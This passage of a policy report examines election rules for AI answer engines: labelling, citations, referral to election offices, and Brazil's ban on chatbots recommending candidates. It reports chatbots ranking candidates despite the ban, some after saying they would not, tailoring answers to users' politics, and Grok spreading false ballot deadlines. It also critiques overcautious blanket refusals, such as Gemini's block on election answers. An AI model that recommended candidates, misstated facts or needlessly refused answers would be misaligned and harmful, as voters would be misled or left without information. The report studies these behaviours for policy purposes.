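The code also has an optional measure on "provenance information", which concerns the origin of the text. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the time. An answer could include all of that without showing which web page a date it states came from.

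Marks on AI-generated text might help voters indirectly, because an answer engine could check a web page for marks before using it and treat unreviewed AI text with more suspicion. The benefit would be limited, because a site owner can paste the text without its metadata or have another model reword it, and short passages may never have had a mark.

### American state laws on synthetic media

American legislators have concentrated on fake pictures and recordings of candidates. By the end of 2025, 28 states had passed laws on AI-made or manipulated media in election campaigns. A typical law applies to anyone who distributes realistic images, audio or video of a person knowing they are fake. Often it also requires intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Many of the laws allow fakes that carry a disclaimer, but Texas and Minnesota ban them outright. Several of these laws have faced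 free speech challenges, which a later section covers.

Many of these laws also apply only in a window before the vote. Texas's law covers only video and applies for 30 days, while Michigan's applies for 90. Minnesota's window begins 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or when absentee voting starts. The shorter windows cover a fake scandal in the last week of a campaign, but a 30-day window can open after voter registration has closed, too late to cover false content about registering.

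An ordinary written answer falls outside almost all of these laws because it isn't an image or a recording. New York's law is a partial exception because its definition of "materially deceptive media" mentions text, but the material must also look or sound indistinguishable from reality and depict something that didn't happen. A wrong deadline doesn't meet that definition because it doesn't depict anything. An invented quotation from a candidate comes a little closer to meeting it, but the law also requires the distributor to know that the material is deceptive, and a provider usually won't know about one bad answer.

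Florida's definition of generative AI includes text. But its disclaimer rule applies only to political advertisements that appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot's reply.

Newer proposals have kept the same focus. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996*, introduced in January 2026, would require a disclosure on paid political advertisements that contain AI-made images, audio or video. The penalty would be up to $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for later ones. The bill covers search advertising, but a campaign that bought a text-only advertisement beside a chatbot's answer would not have to disclose anything, even if AI had written the whole advertisement.

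California's AI Transparency Act, which applies beyond elections, requires providers of large generative AI systems to mark the images, video and audio those systems make. This law, too, does not cover text.

### Laws and bills on chatbots

A 2018 California law on bots covers text. It bans using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot being artificial, in order to deceive them about the content and so influence a vote or a purchase. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defence.

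The law fits a campaign that runs hundreds of fake supporter accounts on social media. It does little about answer engines, because a service that openly presents itself as AI isn't hiding what it is, even when it gives wrong deadlines. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which describes Grok's account on X better than a private conversation with ChatGPT.

A New Jersey Assembly bill introduced on March 10, 2026, would require a disclosure when generative AI operates a chatbot that provides election-related information, according to FastDemocracy's *A 4729* (2026). The science and technology committee approved the bill within a week and sent it to the state and local government committee, the last step FastDemocracy lists.

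Telling ChatGPT's users that its answers are AI-generated would add almost nothing. The disclosure would matter more on the website of a county clerk or a campaign, where voters could easily mistake a chat window called "Ask Maria" for a member of staff. A voter who thinks an election official has confirmed a date has little reason to check it. But even there, the disclosure would only tell voters that the text came from an AI. A requirement to link the official page behind each date would be more useful and not much longer to write.

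### South Korea and India

South Korea has gone further than the American states in requiring disclosure of AI-generated text. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what the service produces. Its election law bans realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote and requires labels on them at other times.

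India amended its rules for online services in February 2026 to require prominent labels and embedded identifiers on synthetic content that looks or sounds real. The rules cover audio and visual material, so a typed answer about a polling date needs no label. India also does not require an answer engine to show where a claim came from. Brazil has labelling rules for campaigns, which a later section covers along with its wider limits on AI in elections.

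### Whether labels change what readers believe

Experiments only partly support the case for labels, which is that people who know a machine wrote something will treat it with the right amount of caution.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The AI label lowered trust in both true and false headlines.

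In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. Some readers were told that AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some got no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Most people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how much the arguments persuaded them.

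The two results are compatible, since a reader can doubt a bare headline and still accept an argument that seems sensible. Neither experiment tested voting instructions, so applying the results to voting deadlines involves some guesswork. Still, an answer engine would put the same label on right and wrong answers, so the label would not help voters tell which ones to doubt. It might even lead some people to doubt a correct answer.

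### Whether citations support the answer

Unlike labels, citations can let a voter check a particular claim. Most engines already provide them without any legal duty to do so, but a citation can still be useless to the voter.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations of four engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because some sentences had no citation. A legal duty would have to cover both sentences without full support and citations that don't support their sentence, or a provider could improve its score by citing less.

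Later tests found similar weaknesses. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by its sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists graded about 3,000 answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. All of these models are now old and current ones probably do better, but the Munich ruling against Google suggests that the problem hasn't gone away.

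An answer engine that cites mostly government sites is using appropriate sources, but each page may still not support the sentence it is cited for. An answer can also match its cited page and still give the wrong date if the page is old and the election office never took it down.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who checked the citations. Since many users don't click, a rule that only required a link could make wrong answers more believable.

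A better rule would require the engine to quote the line containing the deadline, next to the link and the date of the page. A voter or regulator could then check the answer against the source in seconds. The rule would still not catch omissions, because an engine could accurately quote one deadline from an official page and leave out an earlier one that applied to the voter.

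## Duties to refer voters to election authorities

A deferral duty would require an answer engine to send voters to the election office's own page, where they can see every deadline listed, including any the engine left out. No law in the United States or the European Union appears to impose such a duty on answer engines. Several large providers refer voters anyway, partly because election officials have pressed them to.

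### Three ways to refer a voter

An engine can refuse to answer and link to the election authority, or it can answer and add the link. The provider can also leave the answer unchanged and have the app show a banner next to it.

| Form | "What is the last day I can register?" | "Who should I vote for?" | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a link | No date, only a link to the election office | No name, perhaps a link to the official candidate list | Blocks harmless questions; leaves people who don't click with nothing |
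| Answer with a link | A date, plus the office's page | A discussion of the candidates, plus the official list | The model omits the link or picks the wrong page |
| Banner | Whatever date the model gives, with a fixed notice beside it | Often nothing | The software misses the question, or the voter ignores the banner |

Of these options, only refusing to answer rules out giving a wrong date, but it also withholds correct dates. Refusing also depends on software that recognises election questions. A filter based on words such as "vote" and "ballot" would miss "I turn 18 in October, am I too late to sign up?", and it might block a student who asks how officials counted votes in 1876. Filters can also behave differently between languages, as the 2024 tests of Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini showed.

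An answer with a link gives the voter a date at once and a way to check it, but the link can be wrong. If the engine misidentifies the voter's state, it will link to the wrong election office. An official page can also be out of date, which is why de la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for old PDFs and pages from past elections that are still online. They also found that literal translation made some Spanish answers confuse polling places with county election offices, which could send a voter to the wrong building on Election Day.

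A banner avoids some of these problems because the provider sets its wording and link in advance. Anthropic says Claude's banner appears when a Claude.ai user asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information. The sample that Bernard describes also warns that the model's information may be outdated. Anthropic's list of topics doesn't include choosing a candidate, so "Who should I vote for?" may not trigger the banner. People who use Claude through another company's app may not see it either.

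The banner links to TurboVote, a nonprofit service. The banner would not satisfy a law that required a link to the state's election office, so legislators would have to decide whether a link to such a service is enough.

### How Grok came to link to Vote.gov

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok stating that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more* (2024) explains that the answer wrongly suggested Vice President Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot. All nine states still allowed changes to the presidential candidates.

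Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time, and it carried a disclaimer asking them to verify its answers. The error still spread, because users copied the answer into posts that reached millions of people. Grok repeated the error for more than a week, until X corrected it on July 31.

On August 5, after the correction, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They asked him to have Grok direct anyone with questions about US elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. They noted that ChatGPT already did this under a partnership between OpenAI and the association.

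X gave the officials most of what they wanted. By August 26, Grok was opening its answers to election questions with a line directing users to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site (Fortune, 2024). The line appeared when a question contained election-related terms (The Decoder, 2024). The officials welcomed the change and described both sites as trustworthy (ABC News, *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*, 2024).

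The letter did not accuse X of breaking any law or threaten a penalty. It probably worked because the error was embarrassing, the request was easy to meet and a competitor had already agreed to do the same. But X could remove the line at any time. By June 2026, Bernard had found that Grok's maker, xAI, had no clear election policy.

The line also probably would not have stopped the original error. Grok still gave its own answer underneath, and anyone sharing a screenshot could crop the line out. Vote.gov mainly helps people register, so a user who clicked might not have learned whether Harris could still get on the ballot in Ohio.

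### How often voters got a referral in 2026

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before Election Day, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's answers now included voting information from Democracy Works, with links to official sources. The announcement came too late for anyone who still needed to register in a state that closes registration thirty days before the election.

Anthropic relied on Claude's banner, and Google's election page mentioned direct links to official resources. Bernard found no 2026 statement from Meta or Microsoft on how their chatbots would direct voters.

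The best figures on referral come from tests that the States United Democracy Center ran in January and February, before ChatGPT's October change. The researchers recorded whether each answer mentioned the state's election website and whether it linked directly to it.

| Service and question | Mentioned the state site | Linked to it directly |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, nearest polling place | 88.2% | 82.4% |
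| ChatGPT, all other questions | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Google's written summaries, nearest polling place | 100% | 66.7% |
| Google's written summaries, all other questions | 50% | 26.4% |
| Google's link-only results, all questions | 0% | 0% |

Overall, ChatGPT mentioned the state site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google did in 55.6% of its written summaries. Answers about polling places mentioned it much more often, because an engine that doesn't know the voter's address has to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. An engine can answer a question about a registration deadline with a date, so it has less need to refer the voter elsewhere. Answers about candidates mentioned the state site least often and had almost no direct links to state election sites. ChatGPT's answers about races for governor averaged more than five Wikipedia links each.

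The zeros for Google's link-only results reflect a strict definition of referral. These results had about ten links each, and in the signed-out tests an average of 1.6 went to state government sites. The researchers counted no referral because nothing told the voter which link to trust. That is fair, but a voter who recognised the official address could still click on it.

De la Fuente and colleagues studied referrals in answers to loaded questions, such as whether hackers can get into voting machines. The models referred users to official sources in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 and Grok did so more than 90% of the time in both languages, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 42% of the time in English and 40% in Spanish. Grok's high score shows that a model can refer users reliably even when its maker has no clear election policy.

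Neither study measured Claude's banner. States United did not test Claude, and de la Fuente's team used it through a developer interface, which does not show the banner. Outsiders therefore don't know how often the banner failed to appear when it should have.

### Laws and bills

The Digital Services Act guidelines recommend giving voters official information, but they don't bind providers. In the United States, Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted nearly 100 bills on chatbots in state legislatures in 2026. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sorted the main requirements in such bills as of February. Their categories include telling users they are talking to an AI, checking ages, preventing harmful content and protecting data, but not referring voters to election authorities.

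The New Jersey bill on election chatbots comes closest in subject to a referral duty, but it requires only an AI notice, so a chatbot that gave the wrong deadline without a link to an election authority could still comply. According to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), the bill covers information about dates, eligibility, registration, mail ballots and polling places, and would impose penalties of $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. LegiList's *A 4729* lists the bill's latest action as May 11, 2026, when it was in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

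New York's legislature has approved a bill that would require generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate, Pluribus News reports in *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*. The warning would alert voters that an election date given by the system could be wrong, but would not direct them to a source for the correct date.

A duty to refer voters to election authorities would have a precedent in American law. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user, to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, and a state office will publish the data.

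Lawmakers could adapt crisis-line referral rules for elections with two changes. Answer engines would need to refer voters to the election office for where they live, whereas a single crisis line can serve the whole country. Regulators would also need to know what share of election questions led to a link, because they could learn little about missed referrals from a raw count.

Politicians still rely on letters to AI companies. In May 2026, the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026) published a joint letter complaining that AI answers based on Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube and Yelp favour whichever side floods those sites with its material.

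### Whether referral helps voters

States United argues for official sites mainly because election authorities run them. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first, and no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for accuracy. Official sites also often let voters act on the information. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on it*, Isabel Linzer of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology urges companies to connect chats directly to sites where people can register.

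A link to the election office can also help when the model gets the date wrong, but only if people click it, and many don't. For those who don't, the link might do harm by making the wrong date look official, as citations can.

Official information can also be hard to find or out of date. In de la Fuente's test, no model answered more than 70% of the English questions about Arizona accurately and completely. Even GPT-5.5, which relied mostly on government sites, had its worst result there. The researchers suspect that current information was hard to find online. If so, a voter sent to the state's website might have struggled too, though a person may notice a correction that software misses.

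The strongest argument against refusing to answer is that voters may not do the research themselves. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but AI tools have since become more accurate. Refusals can also leave voters with less information. Google replaced written summaries that had averaged about 225 words with nine words above a list of links.

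For a registration deadline, giving the date with a link to the state's own page therefore seems better than refusing, as long as the engine is usually right, because the voter gets an answer and can check it in one step. Refusing makes more sense for a polling place when the engine doesn't have the address, or for a rule that a court changed that morning. This is a judgement about how voters are likely to behave. States United calls referral the most important measure of usefulness to voters, but its researchers recorded what the answers contained, not whether anyone followed the links or managed to vote.

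### Chatbots run by election authorities

An election authority can also answer questions with its own chatbot. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections, offers ChatVote on its website and in its e-Título voter app. The chatbot uses AI to answer questions about polling places, biometric registration, the election calendar and how to justify not voting, since voting is compulsory for most Brazilians. By October 23, 2026, the court had also offered it to regional electoral courts for their own sites, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026).

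Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026) announced ChatVote, the court's AI tool, on September 23, eleven days before the first round. News of the offer to the regional courts came two days before the runoff. Brazil closes its voter roll about five months before an election, so the tool came too late to help anyone register for this one.

Arizona has taken a more cautious approach. Users of its BallotBot can only tap preset options, on topics such as registration deadlines, voting by mail and ballot tracking. Anyone who taps "Something else" gets a phone number and an email address. StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections* points out that a tool this limited doesn't need AI. Users can't ask it whom to vote for, and officials can check every answer in advance. But a voter with an unusual problem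 still has to wait for office hours.

Official chatbots can also be inaccurate. New York City's general chatbot gave wrong or misleading answers on many issues, and then-mayor Eric Adams kept it running despite the criticism. The advantage of an official bot is that voters know which public office is responsible for its answers. Its main weakness is that voters have to visit the authority's website or app to find it, and someone who is already asking ChatGPT may never do so.

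## Bans on recommending parties and candidates

Since March 2026, Brazil has barred AI services from telling voters whom to choose, under a rule written specifically for these services. The rule was first tested in the general election of October 4, with a runoff on October 25. A service can answer a question about a deadline by linking to an election authority, but no authority will recommend a candidate.

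### The Brazilian rule

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed rules for each election and must finish them by March 5 of the election year. On March 2, 2026, its judges unanimously amended their standing rules on campaign advertising. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added paragraph 1-C to Article 28. The new paragraph binds companies that offer AI systems as online services. It sets no minimum number of users, so it covers Claude and DeepSeek as well as ChatGPT.

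Even if the user asks, these companies may not:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly
- create or alter pictures or video that show a candidate in a sexual or nude scene
- produce campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women

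Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The ban applies even in private conversations with a chatbot, even though a Brazilian can recommend a candidate to a friend in a private message, because the resolution exempts such messages from its advertising rules.

The ban is a duty of result, so a recommendation breaches it even if the model was carefully trained or the user kept asking. Claude's advice to Taylor to vote for Karen Bass would have been a clear breach in Brazil. It is less clear whether ChatGPT's offer to compare candidates on criteria that Adam Johnson chose would have been one.

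Paragraph 1-C has no start or end date, and the resolution took effect on publication. But parties don't register their candidates until August, and elsewhere the resolution refers separately to "pre-candidates". A company could therefore argue that before then the ban didn't protect people who only hoped to run. Much of the published testing took place in that period. But the argument wouldn't excuse ranking parties, and accepting it would leave voters unprotected while many of them form their first impressions.

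### Compliance plans, labels and the 72-hour blackout

Article 125-B of the same resolution also requires companies to write a compliance plan that sets out their measures for each rule, indicators for tracking them, deadlines and expected results.

The court's president set out the details in an ordinance signed on July 28, which lets companies keep data about their AI confidential, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026). Correio do Povo's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* reports that the final version was looser than an earlier one but still required mechanisms to stop chatbots from influencing votes. The plans were due on August 16, seven weeks before the first round.

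According to Souza (2026), in *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026*, OpenAI's plan lists stress tests and safeguards against voting recommendations and electoral favouritism. OpenAI also warns that it can't guarantee error-free results, because such a guarantee would be incompatible with the nature of AI models. The warning is honest, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that even one recommendation breaches. Souza lists Google, Meta and X among the companies that also filed plans, but not Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity. On September 14, less than three weeks before the vote, the court was still reviewing the plans.

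The labelling rule requires anyone who uses AI-made or AI-altered images or sound in campaign advertising to say so prominently and name the technology. It does not apply to a chatbot's typed answer to a voter.

From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, the court also bans anyone from publishing, reposting or paying to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. Online services must remove such content immediately.

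Researchers at three Brazilian digital rights groups doubt that the blackout adds much. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, point out that a 2024 rule already bans deepfakes at all times, although the electoral courts haven't settled what a deepfake is. They presume the court had in mind a fake video from the 2025 Buenos Aires city election. The video, which circulated hours before voting began, showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing an ally's candidacy.

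A private answer from a chatbot probably falls outside the blackout because nobody publishes it. But a user who posted an AI answer containing an invented quotation from a candidate could breach the rule, because it covers statements as well as images and voices.

### What a breach costs

Paragraph 1-C doesn't specify a penalty. The electoral lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that the court could order a daily fine (*Chatbots at the ballot box*, The Star, 2026), but no rule sets the amount in advance and a company could challenge it. A daily fine also works best against a company that keeps disobeying an order, and does little about recommendations that voters have already read.

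Brazil's elections statute has an older fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais for breaking the rules on internet campaigning. The fine applies to the user responsible for the content and to anyone who knowingly benefited. Neither description fits a company whose software wrote the text, and 30,000 reais would be a trivial amount for Google or OpenAI.

The court can withdraw a company's permission to sell election advertising. Only Meta and the video app Kwai sell it, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. So among the makers of the main answer engines, only Meta has a permission that the court can withdraw without a lawsuit. For the rest, the court depends on parties and prosecutors to bring cases, and it is short of staff to monitor the companies itself.

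Two other parts of the resolution probably don't help enforce the ban. One makes online services jointly liable if they fail to take down unlawful AI content immediately, which only makes sense for content that stays online. The other lets judges require the defendant to prove that AI content was lawful, but it covers only the rules on labels, deepfakes and disinformation, not paragraph 1-C. Someone who accuses a chatbot of recommending a candidate therefore has to prove it in the ordinary way.

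### How the services answered before and after the ban

The best-known evidence comes from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which tested seven services in March 2026, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for every question.

ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) lists the 12 questions from May. Six ask who is running for president, whom to vote for, and who would be the best president overall and on crime, health and the economy. Five ask who would be the best governor, each for a different state, and the last asks whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable. The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates.

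| Service | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

ITS Rio emphasises that ranking increased on average when the rule should have reduced it, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six services fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta AI had refused election questions in March, and in early April Meta replaced the underlying model with Muse Spark. Most likely, the block disappeared with the old model and nobody at Meta made the new one comply with the ban. This reflects badly on Meta, but it isn't evidence that the industry as a whole reacted to the rule by ranking more.

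The figures for single services are also uncertain. The May percentages are all consistent with 11 scored answers per service, presumably because the question about voting machines doesn't call for a ranking. Claude's 55% would then be 6 answers out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 79%. The changes for Claude and DeepSeek could partly reflect chance or the slight adjustments ITS Rio made to its questions between rounds. Meta AI's jump from 0% to 100% is too large to explain that way.

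What the test does establish is that ranking was common two months after the ban, at least as ITS Rio defines it.

### What counts as ranking

No court had yet interpreted the word, so ITS Rio treated any ranking of candidates as forbidden, whatever the criterion. This included answers that listed candidates in order of their poll numbers.

The answers it reproduces vary widely. When asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude said it would not be appropriate to name one, then gave an overview of the race that began with Lula, the sitting president, and his lead in the polls. DeepSeek declined to recommend anyone for governor of São Paulo and suggested consulting the electoral courts. Grok went much further on crime, telling the user, under the heading of a practical recommendation, to regard Ronaldo Caiado as having the best proven record of reducing violence.

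Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the "strongest name" for governor of São Paulo, citing polls and an 82.5% chance of winning on the betting site Polymarket. Brazil's monetary council had banned this kind of election betting contract a month earlier. ITS Rio objects that the question was who would be the best governor, not who was most likely to win.

Some of these answers are lawful only if "rank" is read loosely. The looser reading in the table forbids listing parties or candidates in a particular order only if that order expresses a judgement about who deserves the vote.

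| Answer to "Who is the best candidate?" | Any ordering is ranking | Only ordering by merit is ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal with a link to the electoral court | Lawful | Lawful |
| All candidates in alphabetical order | Doubtful, since even this is an order | Lawful |
| Candidates in the order of their poll numbers | Breach | Probably lawful |
| Only the leading candidates, unranked | Breach if it counts as prioritising them | Doubtful |
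| "On crime, Caiado has the best record" | Breach | Breach |
| The candidate closest to the user's stated views | Breach | Breach, as a recommendation |

The resolution's wording gives some support to ITS Rio. It lists "rank" and "prioritise" separately from "recommend", so those words presumably forbid more than recommendations. But Nunes Marques's explanation mentions only recommendations, and any list of names must have some order. Taken literally, the strict reading would stop an engine from answering "Who is ahead in the polls?", a question Brazilian newspapers answer every week.

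A better test would depend on the question as well as the answer. A table of poll results directly answers a user who asks who is ahead. If the user asks "Who is the best candidate?", the same table implies that the most popular candidate is the best one. Under this test, many of the answers that ITS Rio counted would still be breaches, but an accurate poll table would not be unlawful in itself.

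Leaving candidates out can matter as much as the order in which an engine lists them. ITS Rio found that few services mentioned presidential hopefuls with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. Claude's answer about the best candidate, which ITS Rio reproduces, includes neither of them. An engine that refuses to rank candidates can still give most voters the impression that only a handful of people are running.

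### From complaints to the October vote

Journalists began finding breaches soon after the rule took effect. The Star reported in April that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked candidates when AFP asked them for the best ones. ChatGPT named Tarcísio, who had already ruled out a presidential run, and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options. The chatbots placed Lula between second and fifth, while his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini's answers depend on users' prompts, but the ban applies even when a user asks for a ranking.

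To test whether answers changed with the voter, the campaign group Eko put 25 questions to four services between June 24 and July 1, posing as three invented people, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated views. Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that the services sometimes adapted their answers to the person's politics and that some answers recommended candidates. Eko also judged 24% of Meta AI's answers partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% each for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini.

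A ban on recommending candidates differs from a requirement to be even-handed. An engine that recommends a right-wing candidate to right-wing voters and a progressive one to progressive voters might help both campaigns equally, but it would still breach the Brazilian rule in each of those conversations.

In July four civil society groups asked the electoral prosecutors to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The prosecutors opened an inquiry and asked six companies to respond to the studies, which by then included further rounds of ITS Rio's tests. Meta isn't among the six that Bahia Notícias lists, even though Meta AI had ranked candidates in every scored answer in May. On August 27 the prosecutors also asked the court's disinformation unit what it had learned from its meetings with AI companies.

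On September 2, the unit replied to the prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The newsletter argues that the court was too generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots that refused to choose a candidate and then chose one anyway.

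The unit's view and ITS Rio's figures conflict less than they appear to, because they differ in date and standard. ITS Rio had counted any ranking in May, while the unit was replying in September about recommendations. Companies had months in between to change their systems, and the court had been meeting with them. An answer like Claude's, which declined to choose and then summarised the polls, could count as responsible under the unit's standard and as a breach under ITS Rio's. But "extremely responsible" would be a poor description of Grok's advice on crime, so either the tools had improved or the unit hadn't tried such questions.

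At least one company had become more restrictive. Google put a "preventive block" on Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and the electoral calendar, according to Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026). Google described this as a global measure against outdated and false information, so the Brazilian ban may not have caused it. The block also went further than the ban requires, since paragraph 1-C doesn't stop an engine from giving the date of the runoff.

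The ban doesn't cover everything that worried researchers. InternetLab, a research centre, found that generative AI services had reinforced distrust of the electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). An answer can cast doubt on voting machines without mentioning a candidate. Someone could call such an answer indirect favouritism, because former president Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, built much of a campaign on doubts about the machines, but that would stretch the rule.

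In October the court asked Google to respond to a complaint that Gemini and AI Mode had attributed false statements to Lula, according to Fraga (2026), in *TSE cobra explicações do Google após IA atribuir falas falsas a Lula*. On October 23, two days before the runoff, a judge of the court gave Meta and X 24 hours to report on their rules for AI and political content. The order came in a case that Lula's campaign had brought against Flávio Bolsonaro's ticket. The case was mostly about social media, but the campaign also alleged that Grok treated the candidates unevenly, according to Bahia Notícias' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem regras sobre IA*.

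These orders required explanations. No fine against an AI company for breaking paragraph 1-C, and no order to stop a particular kind of recommendation, appears to have become public before the runoff. The rule may still have had an effect, since OpenAI wrote its compliance plan around it and prosecutors used it to question six companies. But any voter who received a forbidden recommendation in September could still have acted on it when voting.

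### What critics say about the rule

Brazilian civil society groups mostly supported the ban, and several had proposed something like it. Boselli and colleagues call it very welcome because chatbots give political answers in private, where nobody else can spot an error or a bias. They are more critical of the compliance plans, which the resolution doesn't clearly require companies to publish. They fear that unpublished plans will become a formality. They also read the duty as applying only to companies that sell election advertising, but the July ordinance applied it more broadly, including to services that generate content.

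A different criticism is that the ordinance pushes companies to remove too much. Rechmann and Ramalho (2026), in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos*, warn that companies may take down election content preemptively to show the court that their measures work. They are mainly concerned with posts, but an answer engine could look compliant even more easily by refusing every question that mentions the election.

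### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

The Netherlands had no such ban when its data protection authority tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. Dutch voters have long used online voting aids such as StemWijzer, which ask for their views on a fixed list of statements and show which parties share those views. The authority wanted to know whether chatbots could serve the same purpose, so it gave them the views of invented voters who matched particular parties.

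The chatbots matched voters to parties poorly. In 56% of cases they put one of two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, and one chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched their positions exactly. In the actual election, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won less than a third of the seats.

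The chatbots tended to recommend the biggest or best-known party on a voter's side of the spectrum, at the expense of smaller parties and those in the centre. A regulator that checked only for left-right balance could miss this bias. The authority urged providers to keep their chatbots from giving voting advice.

The test used 2025 models, and newer ones may match voters to parties more accurately. It is still the best evidence for an abstention duty because it compared the advice with a known right answer. The Brazilian studies could show that an engine had named a favourite, but not that the favourite was wrong for that voter. The reach of such advice is less certain. According to The Star, Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, found that about one in ten people were likely to use chatbots to look for information about candidates in the Dutch election.

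### Voting advice under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act doesn't forbid voting advice, but it may classify systems that give it as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before putting the systems on the market.

This class includes any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote (Annex III, point 8(b)). It excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Whether a general chatbot is included depends on what "intended" means. The Act generally defines a system's intended purpose as the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and no provider of a general chatbot advertises it as a way to influence elections.

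The European Commission proposed an answer in draft guidelines in 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a paper by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy organisations, explains that a system must be "directed towards electoral influence", and that being capable of it by accident isn't enough. The influence doesn't have to succeed, and it doesn't matter whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs the system. The table shows how the draft would treat the systems closest to answer engines.

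| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A voting aid that asks for a user's views and presents the closest party | High-risk |
| A campaign's chatbot that tries to win voters over | High-risk |
| A general chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice | Not high-risk |
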